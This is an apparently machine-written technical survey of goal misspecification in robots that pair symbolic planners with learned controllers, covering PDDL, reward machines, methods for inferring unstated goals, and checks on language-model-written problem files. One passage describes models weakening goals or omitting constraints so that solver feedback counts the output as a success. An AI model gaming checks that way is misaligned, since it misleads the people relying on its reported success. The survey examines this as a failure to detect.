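# Where goal misspecification enters between symbolic planners and learned controllers

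## Planners, learned skills and the route a goal takes between them

Some robots and other AI agents combine a symbolic planner with learned controllers. The planner is a program that decides what to do next by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting state to a described goal. The controllers, usually neural networks, turn camera images and joint readings into the movements that carry out those actions. A person states the task once, in words or in a formula, but the task passes through several more representations before any motor turns, and its meaning can shift in each of them. Goal misspecification is a gap between the goal the system received and the goal the person had in mind, which lets the system satisfy the first without achieving the second.

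Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, propose a robot of this type for clearing workspaces and handling surgical instruments. Its symbolic half is a task graph in which each node holds an instruction and the visible conditions for starting, success and failure. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and an instruction into motor commands, executes whichever node the graph makes available. The robot then uses cameras to check whether the expected change has happened.

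People build such hybrids because each part supplies something the other lacks. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can fetch a book. If its planner has separate descriptions of picking up, carrying and placing, the robot can also work out how to fetch a book and a vase without being programmed for that task or shown how to do it. The learned controller handles grasps and approaches that are hard to specify by hand. Training can also take much less time. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with vision-language-action models working alone. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the hybrid solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time and the standard models 34%. On a harder version absent from training, the scores were 78% and zero.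 The hybrid trained in 34 minutes, while the standard models took more than a day and a half. The puzzle favours planners, though, because its rules are few and exact and its goal is unambiguous.

One older reason for hybrids, that language models failed at even simple planning tasks, no longer holds. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, while the strongest classical planner solved 234. A separate symbolic layer is now justified more by having the task written out in a form that people and programs can check. However, as Quartey notes, a plan can satisfy a specification that misstates the instruction.

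### States, actions and goals

A planner works on a description of the world made of predicates, statements that are either true or false, such as "the mug is on the table". A state is the set of predicates true at one moment, and any predicate not in the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, the changes it is assumed to cause. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) introduced the standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, for a planning competition. A PDDL task consists of a domain file, which lists the predicates and actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

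Take a household robot and the instruction "clear the kitchen table". The table holds a mug, a plate and a passport. The person wants the crockery in the cupboard and the passport somewhere safe. Whoever configures the robot writes the goal as "nothing is on the table", and the robot has one relevant skill, which discards objects. In slightly abbreviated PDDL:

```
(define (domain kitchen)
  (:predicates (on-table ?x) (in-bin ?x))
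  (:action discard
    :parameters (?x)
    :precondition (on-table ?x)
    :effect (and (in-bin ?x)
                 (not (on-table ?x)))))

(define (problem clear-table)
  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects mug plate passport)
  (:init (on-table mug) (on-table plate)
         (on-table passport))
  (:goal (and (not (on-table mug))
              (not (on-table plate))
              (not (on-table passport)))))
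```

Each action a has preconditions pre(a), a set add(a) of predicates it makes true and a set del(a) of predicates it makes false. The action is usable in state s when pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). Three objects and two predicates give six true-or-false facts and so 2⁶ = 64 conceivable states, of which the robot can reach eight. The planner returns a three-step plan that discards the mug, the plate and the passport in some order. Every step is legal and the final state satisfies the goal. If a second action put objects in a drawer at equal cost, the planner could still discard the passport, because plans that store it and plans that bin it would tie.

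In PDDL, an action leaves unchanged every predicate its effects do not mention. A domain description therefore need not list everything a movement leaves alone, but the search also excludes any consequence that nobody wrote down. The first example in the manual by Ghallab and colleagues involves a similar issue. A briefcase at home contains a paycheck, and moving the briefcase moves whatever is inside. The user wants the briefcase and a dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home, and the goal has a clause for each. Without the paycheck clause, the shortest plan is to put the dictionary in the briefcase and take it to the office with the paycheck still inside.

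*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives a definition that covers both cases. Let D be the robot's domain model, I its starting state, G the written goal and G* the person's real one. The written goal is misaligned if at least one action sequence, run from I under D, ends in a state that satisfies G but not G*, even if the planner would not choose that sequence. Misalignment therefore depends on D and I as well as on the goals. For example, the goal "nothing is on the table" does no harm when the table holds only junk mail.

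### Policies, options and reward machines

For learned controllers, researchers usually use a different formalism, the Markov decision process (MDP), which is a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The reward r(s, a, s′) is the number the agent receives when action a takes it from state s to state s′, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and reinforcement learning adjusts it by trial and error to raise the expected discounted sum of rewards. A policy can also come from imitation. Chavan and colleagues, for example, trained their robot on 231 episodes of a person operating the arms remotely.

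An action in an MDP may be a small movement of one joint, so "discard the mug" can take many actions. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) connects these two scales with the option, a controller defined by a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I ⊆ S contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option terminates when the door is open.

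In this framework, a skill can stop without succeeding. Sutton and colleagues describe an arm controller that stops either when the joints are close enough to the target or when an unexpected event has carried it outside the range it was built for. They also allow options to time out, which requires a termination condition that depends on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state. Quartey concludes that planners cannot treat the end of a skill as proof that its intended effects hold.

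Symbols can also enter learning through the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed reward machines in 2018 and set out the full theory in *Reward Machines* (2020). A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs reward as it changes state. In its simple form it is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ over a set P of symbols, where U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state and F is a set of terminal states. The function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the set of symbols that are true now, and gives the next machine state; δᵣ takes the same inputs and gives a reward. The symbols come from a detector, the labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^P, which takes each step in the environment and outputs the set of symbols that are true of it.

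In the running example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), an agent on an office floor must collect coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine has two non-terminal states, u₀ and u₁. It stays in u₀ until it receives the label *coffee*, then moves to u₁. In u₁, the label *office* without *decoration* ends the episode with a reward of 1. In either state, the label *decoration* ends the episode with no reward. In one run, the agent moves left to the coffee machine, right again, then down twice to the office. The labels, including the one for the starting square, are {}, {coffee}, {}, {} and {office}. The reward machine stays in u₀ after the first label, moves to u₁ on the second, and enters its accepting state on the fifth.

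The agent's position is the same at the office door with or without coffee, so position alone cannot determine the reward. The machine state records whether the agent has collected coffee. This makes the reward Markovian over pairs of environment state and machine state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted to make learning more efficient. An agent with access to the automaton can exploit the stages of the task and learn from less experience than one that receives only numerical rewards.

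For the kitchen robot, a reward machine with one working state would be enough. It gives a reward of 1 when the label *table-empty* appears, then stops. Putting things in the cupboard earns the same reward as putting them in the bin, and because γ discounts later rewards, training favours whichever is quicker. If the bin is next to the table, the robot learns to use the bin, even without a planner.

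### How symbols attach to the world

A labelling function is one form of grounding, the link between a symbol and the states of the world in which it counts as true. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) defines a symbol as the name of a test, together with the set of states that pass it, so joining two symbols with "and" means taking the intersection of their sets. On this account, `(on-table passport)` means the set of scenes the robot's classifier accepts, even if a person would read the words differently. The set inevitably groups different scenes together, such as a dry passport on the table and one lying there in spilled tea. Classifiers also make mistakes because they work from partial views and noisy sensors, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*.

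Konidaris also gives a condition for planning with abstract symbols that can be used to test a written goal. Every concrete state the abstract goal refers to must be one the agent is meant to reach. "Nothing is on the table" fails this test because it is also true of a kitchen with a passport in the bin. The condition is stricter than Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition, which counts only states that some action sequence can reach.

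Konidaris reports from earlier work with Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez that, to plan with a given set of skills, an agent needs symbols for the states where each skill can start and for working out the states where it can end up, and that these symbols are sufficient. *SkillWrapper* (2025) automates a version of this approach, using foundation models to invent predicates from camera images for skills whose inner workings are unknown. A vocabulary that is complete in this sense covers what the skills need but may contain no symbol for whether a document is valuable.

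The household system in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) has two stages, the first of which handles grounding. A vision-language model explores a simulated home, looking into rooms and containers. A fact such as "the apple is in the fridge" enters the symbolic starting state only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction with the object support it. The second stage searches for a plan, and a PDDL model blocks every inapplicable action as the language model writes it. Across two simulators, models of 4 to 27 billion parameters succeeded on 90.3% to 99.5% of tasks. The smallest scored 32.0 percentage points higher in one simulator, and 63.4 higher in the other, than a 27-billion-parameter model that acted directly from images.

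Albinhassan and colleagues guarantee that every plan is executable under the PDDL model. The guarantee holds in the environment only if that model is sound and the symbols refer to the right objects. They used fixed rules to derive the goal formula from each benchmark's annotations, so their test did not cover translating a person's wording into logic. It also did not cover motor control, because the actions were whole steps.

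### From the person to the motor

On its way to a motor, a goal takes six forms, in this order:

1. The intended goal is what the person wants to be true, written down or not. In the kitchen, the crockery should be in the cupboard and the passport safe.
2. The written goal is the formula, automaton or goal clause that the system receives: nothing is on the table.
3. The action model is the planner's list of preconditions and effects. It has discarding as a move from table to bin, and nothing about what happens on the day the bins go out.
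4. Grounding fixes which scenes count as "on the table". A passport hidden under the plate may never enter the starting state.
5. The skill contract ties a symbolic action to an option. The skill must be able to start wherever the preconditions hold, and the listed effects must hold when it stops, or the next skill may have nothing to work with.
6. Low-level behaviour is the movement itself. The arm can put the plate in the bin, exactly as the contract requires, and sweep a glass onto the floor on the way. The broken glass is a side effect, a change that matters to people but that the written goal and the action model do not mention.

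*PEORL* (2018), a system that combines planning with reinforcement learning, formalizes the fifth item. For a symbolic step from state s to state t, the skill's initiation set must equal s, and its probability of stopping when it reaches t must be 1. These conditions alone do not prevent the skill from stopping elsewhere.

Errors at different points on the route can produce the same outcome. The passport may end up in the bin because the written goal allowed it. Even if the goal protects documents, the classifier may mistake the passport for a leaflet. Or the planner may select only the plate, and the gripper may close on the passport beneath it. Someone who looks in the bin afterwards cannot tell which error occurred, and each needs a very different repair.

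### False success and competence failure

Whether anyone looks in the bin depends on the symbolic layer's record of the run. The table compares that record with what the person intended.

| | Intended goal met | Intended goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic layer reports success** | True success: the table is empty, the crockery is in the cupboard and the passport is in a drawer | False success: the table is empty and the passport is in the bin |
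| **Symbolic layer reports failure** | Missed success: everything is in its place, but the detector takes a stain for a plate | Competence failure, if the goal was right: the gripper cannot lift the mug, and the mug stays on the table |

A competence failure is a run that fails because a skill did not work correctly, even though the goal was stated correctly. When the symbolic layer detects the failure, the robot can try again or look for another plan. A false success triggers neither response and counts toward the success rate.

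Whether a botched movement is reported as a failure or a success can depend on the final check. Chavan and colleagues trained their policy to follow a ring drawn on the camera image, then ran it without the ring and with an instruction that mentioned only the "highlighted" destination. In ten trials with a choice of containers, it put the object in the wrong one five times, about what guessing would give. A check that the object is in the correct container would report failure in those cases, while a check only that it has left its starting place would report success. They have not yet evaluated their full loop of choosing, acting and verifying, so their trials do not show how often a robot of this design would catch the mistake.

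Better skills reduce competence failures, but they make the outcome worse when the written goal is wrong. Suppose the goal tells a robot to discard every object, including a passport it should keep, and the robot tries once to discard each. If the skill works six times in ten, the passport survives four runs in ten. If the skill always works, the passport is lost every time, and the robot's log shows a higher success rate.

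## When the person's picture of the system differs from the planner's model

Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot has only seen it put crockery in the cupboard and papers in a drawer, and believes this is its only relevant skill. The owner writes the goal "nothing is on the table". If the owner were right about the robot, this goal would be correct, because a passport could leave the table only by going into the drawer. But the robot can also discard things, so throwing the passport away satisfies the goal too. The PDDL formula is wrong even though it matches the owner's words exactly, so this mistake is separate from any introduced by translating a request into PDDL.

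In the owner's model, the robot can clear three objects in six orders, so there are six shortest plans, all ending with everything put away. The robot's planner can either put each object away or put it in the bin, which gives 2³ = 8 possible outcomes and 8 × 6 = 48 shortest plans. If the planner weights every action equally, the six harmless plans tie with the 42 that put at least one object in the bin.

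Any one of those 42 plans is enough to make the written goal misaligned under the definition in *Goal Alignment*, because it empties the table without putting everything away. The owner's model contains no such plan, so the owner can reread the goal without seeing a fault. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider this mismatch a more basic cause of misspecification than the difficulty of writing reward functions, which most earlier work addressed.

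People can be wrong about the system's situation or usual behavior as well as its abilities. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot immediately pays from the checking account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

### Using the person's own plan

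Asking the owner "Is that all you want?" would probably not help, because the owner would say yes. As Mechergui and Sreedharan point out, nobody who asks for tea remembers to specify that it should contain water. People can answer a question about a particular fact, such as whether they would mind tea made without water, but it is hard to choose which facts to ask about.

Their solution is to use a plan that the person supplies. In their example, a user wants tea and tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good tea leaves from the cupboard. The robot cannot climb ladders, so it cannot follow the plan. But it can simulate the plan in the user's model and see what end state the user expected: tea made with good leaves, and a ladder that the robot has used. This puts limits on the intended goal G*:

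Gᴴ ⊆ G* ⊆ T(πᴴ, Iᴴ, Dᴴ)

The person's intended goal includes everything in the written goal, Gᴴ, and nothing outside the end state they expect, T(πᴴ, Iᴴ, Dᴴ). This is the state reached by running the person's plan πᴴ from the starting state Iᴴ they imagine, under the domain model Dᴴ they attribute to the robot.

The robot first checks whether it can produce the whole expected end state in its own model. If it can, it does so and asks nothing. The kitchen robot would put the passport in the drawer, because the owner's plan ends that way and the robot has the skill. If it cannot produce the whole state, it asks about one fact at a time, in an order that depends partly on how likely each fact f is to belong to the intended goal:

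p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|)

C counts the actions in a plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in the person's model that achieves both the written goal and f. The parameter β sets how closely people are assumed to follow efficient plans. A long plan for making tea is odd if any leaves will do but makes sense if the user wants the good ones, so the fact that the good leaves are used gets a high probability. The robot stops asking questions when it finds a plan that achieves every fact the person has confirmed or not yet been asked about, or when a confirmed fact makes the task impossible. A kitchen robot that could not open the drawer would ask whether it must put the passport away. If the owner said yes, it would report that it had no plan and leave the passport alone.

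Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 problems from five standard planning domains. They deleted one predicate from each goal and made the human's model wrong by randomly removing preconditions and effects. In 13 problems, the robot needed no questions. In the other 12, it asked about roughly 28% to 95% of the candidate facts on average. It asked the most questions, an average of 29.3, in a planetary-rover problem with 55 candidates. The method therefore avoids the most questions when the robot can reproduce what the person expected.

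### Why one reward function may not suit both models

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to Markov decision processes, where the person writes a reward function instead of a goal. It again uses two models, the person's picture of the task (Dᴴ) and the one the robot uses (Dᴿ). Each contains everything in the decision process except the reward.

An expectation set describes what the person wants. Each element is a triple ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩, where Sₑ is a set of states, O is a relation such as "=" or ">", and k is a number between 0 and 1. The triple constrains the policy's occupancy frequency, which measures how often the policy visits those states, with later visits counting for less. "Never let the passport end up in the bin" becomes ⟨states with the passport in the bin, =, 0⟩. A planning function Pᴴ gives the policies the person thinks the robot might follow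 under a given reward.

A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy the person anticipates meets all the expectations in the person's model. Such a function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model violates an expectation in that model. Theorem 1 states that, for some pairs of models and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified.

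The proof sketch uses two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the person has them reversed. Any reward that makes the person expect the robot to reach safety will make the robot press the unsafe switch. This argument holds only if the reward depends on which switch the robot presses. If the person can instead reward the end states, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the robot uses its own correct model to choose the safe switch. The person also approves of this reward.

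A slightly larger example proves the theorem even when end states can carry reward. A night-patrol robot can run program a or program b, and each ends in the barn or the cellar. The owner wants the robot to have some chance of visiting each place, so that an intruder cannot rule out either.

| Program | Where the owner thinks it ends | Where it ends in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| a | Barn or cellar, with equal probability | Cellar |
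| b | Barn | Barn or cellar, with equal probability |

Let r_a and r_b be the rewards for starting each program, and let v_B and v_C be the discounted values of ending in the barn and in the cellar. In the owner's model, only a gives both places a chance, so a must be at least as good as b:

r_a + ½(v_B + v_C) ≥ r_b + v_B, which means r_a − r_b ≥ ½(v_B − v_C)

In the robot's model, only b gives both places a chance. Every optimal policy has to meet the expectation, so b must be strictly better than a:

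r_b + ½(v_B + v_C) > r_a + v_C, which means r_a − r_b < ½(v_B − v_C)

No choice of numbers satisfies both conditions if the reward depends only on the current state and action, as it does in *Expectation Alignment*. If the reward could also depend on where the action leads, the owner could give 10 points when a ends in the barn, 20 when b ends in the cellar and nothing otherwise. The owner would then expect the robot to choose a, but it would choose b. However, an owner who thinks b never ends in the cellar has no reason to include the 20 points.

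Theorem 1 does not show how common such pairs of models are, and it does not rule out a reward that makes the robot behave well. Rewarding b alone would do that here, but the owner would reject it as a mistake. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for the robot to recover. This undermines inverse reward design, which tries to infer the designer's real reward function from the one they wrote. Expectations do carry over from one model to the other, so the robot should try to recover those instead.

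### Inferring expectations from a reward

The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* handles two kinds of expectation: states the robot must visit and states it must avoid. It assumes that the robot has access to the person's model and that the person expects an optimal policy.

1. The robot takes the written reward and finds out which states the optimal policies visit in the person's model. A state that none of them visits may be forbidden. A state that all of them visit may be a goal. Solving a linear program for each state settles the matter.
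2. In its own model, it looks for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. Another linear program finds the policy that breaks these requirements least.
3. If the policy breaks none, the robot follows it. Otherwise it asks about the states involved, with questions such as "Do I need to avoid this state?" It makes confirmed requirements strict, drops the others and searches again.

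In the kitchen robot example, a state with the passport in the bin never occurs in the owner's model, so it goes on the list of possibly forbidden states. The robot can clear the table without entering any state on that list, and does so without asking the owner. It could not infer that this state might be forbidden from the reward values alone, because people often give no penalty to states they think are impossible.

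Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with four grid sizes for each kind and five random versions of each size. In each case, the human's model was wrong about something such as a wall, a doorway or a movable walkway. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 on a 5×5 grid to 14.25 on an 11×11 grid, and average running times ranged from about 3 to 225 seconds. Another method that asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design took less than a second, but its policies violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

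The new algorithm never chooses a policy that violates an expectation, but this guarantee follows from its assumptions. In the tests, it had the exact human model and received correct answers to every question. Mechergui and Sreedharan also leave out ordinary mistakes, such as a bug in the reward code.

### Goals that seem too inevitable to mention

People may not state a goal if they think it will happen anyway. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre on the way, so there seems to be no need to mention them, even if they are part of the point of the trip. An agent that knows about the metro may send the tourist underground, where they would see neither.

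A bottleneck is a state that lies on every path from the start to the goal. Tulli and colleagues treat the bottlenecks in the user's model as candidates for unstated subgoals. To test a state, they attach a large penalty to it and a small reward to the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, some path avoids the state, so it is not a bottleneck. In the kitchen owner's model, the state in which all three objects are in their places is a bottleneck because every route to an empty table reaches it, but the robot's model allows seven other ways to finish.

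The robot starts with a set of possible user models, so it does not need to know the exact one, and collects the bottlenecks from all of them. If one policy can visit every candidate bottleneck, the robot asks nothing. Otherwise it first asks about candidates that it cannot reach at all, because if the user confirms even one, the task is impossible as the user intends it. It then chooses further questions to minimize the expected number it has to ask.

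In simulated trials on 4×4 grids, this strategy needed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, depending on the environment, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for a baseline called Query-All. On 8×8 grids, it needed 3.2, while Query-All needed 11.6 in three of the four environments and 3.2 in the fourth. The evidence is weak, since each configuration had only three trials and the p-values for 6×6 grids, from 0.053 to 0.411, are all above the usual threshold of 0.05. Computation was also slow, with one stage taking more than five minutes on the 8×8 grids.

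The set of possible user models also has to be fairly narrow. If a designer included every possible model, which Tulli and colleagues note could be done in principle, the robot would have to treat every state as a possible subgoal, because any state is a bottleneck in at least one model. Bottlenecks also cover only states the user wants to visit, not ones the user wants to avoid. The tourist might be claustrophobic and refuse to take the metro, but would not think to mention this without having heard of the metro.

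### Shared symbols, correct models and accurate answers

All these methods assume that the person and the robot describe the world in compatible terms. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), which concerns robots that act one step at a time under a user's guidance, makes this assumption explicit by requiring symbols to have a meaning in English. The robot should call an object something like `mug_green$2`, not `object_blob`. Readable names let the robot ask the person questions, but the two may still understand a name differently. If the robot's classifier counts a plate on the drying rack as "put away", the owner's "yes" confirms something the owner did not mean. If the vocabulary has no symbol for an important fact, the robot cannot ask about it.

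The methods also rely on the robot's own model to predict the effects of its actions, and the experiments treat that model as correct. Suppose clearing the plate can knock a glass onto the floor, but neither the owner's model nor the robot's includes this effect. Only differences between the two models prompt questions, so this shared omission would go uncorrected.

In the experiments so far, simulated users answered from the true goal and made no mistakes. If each answer is independently correct 95% of the time, the chance that 14 in a row are correct is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. A mistaken "no" is especially risky because the robot then drops a requirement that the person cares about.

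One user study gives some idea of how often people leave things out. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, gave 30 participants an explicit task for a hospital robot, which was to make sure that the patient had ibuprofen and the doctor in intensive care had an X-ray file. The participants described the task in words and then as a series of steps, and software removed the redundant steps. Of the 28 sets of instructions that Li and Porfirio could analyse, 21 achieved both outcomes, five achieved one and two achieved neither. These numbers stayed the same after participants had a chance to review and change the result.

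Writing steps in an unfamiliar interface is harder than answering yes or no, so the 75% success rate does not measure how accurately people would answer a robot's questions. The rate matters more for *Goal Alignment*, which assumes that the person's plan achieves everything they want, at least in their own model. Some participants may have expected the robot to fill in the missing steps, but others may have forgotten half the task.

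Language models could take over the questioning, since they can read both the user's model and the planner's and can talk to the user. Sikes and Sreedharan tested this on 500 planning problems in which the robot had only part of the goal and the user was wrong about the starting state. The language models were given the user's plan and both descriptions of the starting state, and had to name the complete goal. None of them asked a question, but the prompt had only told them to name the goal. In a second experiment, the prompts told them to ask questions, and another language model that knew the true goal played the user. The table shows how often two of the models named the goal with nothing missing or added, when the final prompt had the same wording in both experiments.

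| Planning domain | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped both models in Blocksworld, but Qwen did worse with them in the other four domains. One reason is that 36% of its answers after asking questions included goals nobody had, compared with 11% before. The simulated user also sometimes gave wrong information, such as saying the list of goals was complete when some were missing. Both models are mid-sized with downloadable weights, and stronger ones may do better.

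Changing the environment can reduce the mismatch without relying on the user's answers. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) measures the difference between the final state a person expects and the one the robot can bring about, then looks for changes to the environment that make it smaller. In its greenhouse example, a person asks a robot to water the plants without understanding how it will do so, and the designer removes a hose that could make the job unsafe. The kitchen owner could likewise move the bin out of the robot's reach, but the robot could then no longer throw away rubbish.

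## Language models that write the goal and the starting state

The owner of the kitchen robot probably does not know PDDL, but they can describe the task in ordinary words and have a language model turn the description into a problem file. This adds a step where the model can misstate the goal, even if the owner understands the robot perfectly and asks for exactly what they want.

LLM+P (Liu et al., 2023) was an early system of this kind. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) reports that LLM+P needed a finished domain file and a worked example in its prompt. Some newer systems, including PDDLCoder, write the domain file too, so they can also get the actions wrong. Many others still start from an expert's domain file.

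### What the checks can catch

Suppose the owner says, "Put the mug and the plate in the cupboard and the passport in the drawer, and use as little battery as you can." The robot's domain file now distinguishes items from places. It has one action for carrying an item from the table quickly and another for carrying it slowly, which uses less battery. A correct problem file would be:

```
(define (problem tidy-table)
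  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects mug plate passport - item
            cupboard drawer - place)
  (:init (on-table mug) (on-table plate)
         (on-table passport)
         (= (battery-used) 0))
  (:goal (and (in mug cupboard)
              (in plate cupboard)
              (in passport drawer)))
  (:metric minimize (battery-used)))
```

The last line, the metric, specifies which quantity the planner should minimize. It is part of PDDL 2.1, which extends the language to handle time and numbers.

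A pipeline can check such a file before the robot moves. The table lists the five checks that *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) applies to every file, with a kitchen example of what each can catch.

| Check | What it tests | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text is valid PDDL | A missing bracket |
| Domain checker | Names, types and numbers of arguments fit the domain file | `(inside mug cupboard)`, when the predicate is `in` |
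| Planner | Some sequence of actions reaches the goal | A starting state without `(on-table plate)`, so that no action can move the plate |
| Plan validator | Every step is legal and the last state satisfies the goal | A plan that carries the plate from the table twice |
| Language-model critic | The file agrees with the description | A goal that leaves out the passport |

Only the critic reads the owner's request. The planner searches for a plan π from the starting state I to the goal G under the domain model D. The validator confirms that G ⊆ T(π, I, D), where T(π, I, D) is the plan's final state. Both G and I come from the file the language model wrote. If the language model left the passport out of G, the validator correctly confirms that the mug and the plate end up in the cupboard, and the file passes.

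The validator mainly protects against a faulty planner. In every setting that Rosa and colleagues report, it approved the same share of files as the planner solved.

Leaving out a goal condition can even help a file pass. A plan that achieves every condition on a list also achieves any part of the list, so deleting a condition can make an unsolvable problem solvable but never makes a solvable one unsolvable. This is a problem for systems that learn from whether the planner finds a plan. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) warns that a model can weaken goals or omit constraints and still produce a solvable file. It therefore measures a "drift rate", which rises as more of the planner's successes come from files that distort the original task.

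Automatic repair has the same weakness. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem in which the model omits the fact that a road connects two places. The planner finds no plan, the error message points to the omission, and the model adds the road. The prompt instructs the model to preserve the task, but the repair loop stops as soon as the file yields a plan. It would also stop if the model added a road that does not exist or removed the delivery from the goal.

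Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, with about 460,000 solvable problems in 13 domains, and used templates to produce the descriptions from the PDDL. The planner could solve 9.7% of the parseable files written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Fine-tuning on the benchmark raised this to 80.1%, and repair raised it to 80.7%. A later stage of training contrasts each reference file with altered versions that are unsolvable or lead to much worse plans. Dropping a goal condition usually shortens the plan, so this selection probably misses many files with wrong goals.

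### Five kinds of error

Each file in the next table passes the first four checks. In the last row, the owner asked the robot to lock the passport in the drawer, but the domain file has no predicate for locks.

| Error | Correct PDDL | What the model writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | `(in passport drawer)` in the goal | Nothing about the passport | The passport stays on the table |
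| Wrong object | `(in plate cupboard)` and `(in passport drawer)` | `(in plate drawer)` and `(in passport cupboard)` | The plate and the passport end up in each other's places |
| Wrong starting fact | `(on-table passport)` in the starting state | `(in passport drawer)` in the starting state | The planner treats the passport as already put away and leaves it |
| Wrong quantity optimized | `(:metric minimize (battery-used))` | No metric | The robot may carry everything quickly and waste battery |
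| Nearest available predicate | None exists | `(in passport drawer)` | The drawer stays unlocked |

A language model can easily drop a condition from a goal when the instruction uses a word such as "all". *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) considers a robot that must move all the dishes from a table to the sink. There are two dishes, and a plan that moves only one can look likely to succeed. The proposed safeguard is to have a language model write the goal first, so that a program can test each plan against it. But if the model lists only one dish in the goal, the incomplete plan passes.

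Starting states go wrong partly because people leave out what seems obvious. In Blocks World, a standard planning domain in which a robot arm stacks blocks, the arm can lift a block only if the file says the block is "clear", meaning nothing is on top of it. Someone who says that a block is at the top of a stack has no reason to add this. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) reports that models often failed to infer the missing fact. If the omission makes the problem unsolvable, the planner's failure to find a plan exposes it. A false fact that makes part of the goal true from the start is harder to notice, because the planner just has less to do.

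Rosa and colleagues give a real example of a missing metric. In the description, a planetary rover had to take a soil sample, send the data to its lander and recharge as few times as possible. The generated file had the right goal and set the recharge counter to zero, but it lacked the instruction to minimize the counter. The file passed all five checks, including the critic.

### Planetarium and its test of equivalence

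To measure how often a model writes the wrong problem, researchers need a correct reference file and a way to compare the model's file with it. Comparing the text does not work, because a model may choose different names for the objects or state facts that the reference leaves implicit. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter test based on graphs and a dataset of 145,918 descriptions, each paired with a PDDL file.

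Their opening example is a tower of two blocks. The goal `(on a b)` is enough if there are only two blocks, since b must then be on the table, a must be clear and the arm must be empty. A goal that lists all four facts is equally correct. One of their incorrect goals requires a clear block on the table and an empty arm, but not that one block be on the other, so a planner can satisfy it without building a tower.

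Two problem files that share a domain file are equivalent if some one-to-one renaming of objects, f, satisfies

f(I₁) = I₂ and f(S₁) = S₂

Here I₁ and I₂ are the starting states, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets of states that satisfy each goal. The algorithm tests this in three steps:

1. It turns each starting state and each goal into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact. Lines connect a fact to its objects and record their order, so `(on a b)` differs from `(on b a)`.
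2. It adds to each goal any fact that must be true in every reachable state satisfying that goal. The short and long versions of the tower goal become identical.
3. It joins each starting state to its goal and checks whether one combined graph can be relabelled to give the other.

Some descriptions, such as "make a tower of height 3", do not specify which objects to use. For those, the algorithm compares the starting states and the goals separately, so any choice of blocks is acceptable.

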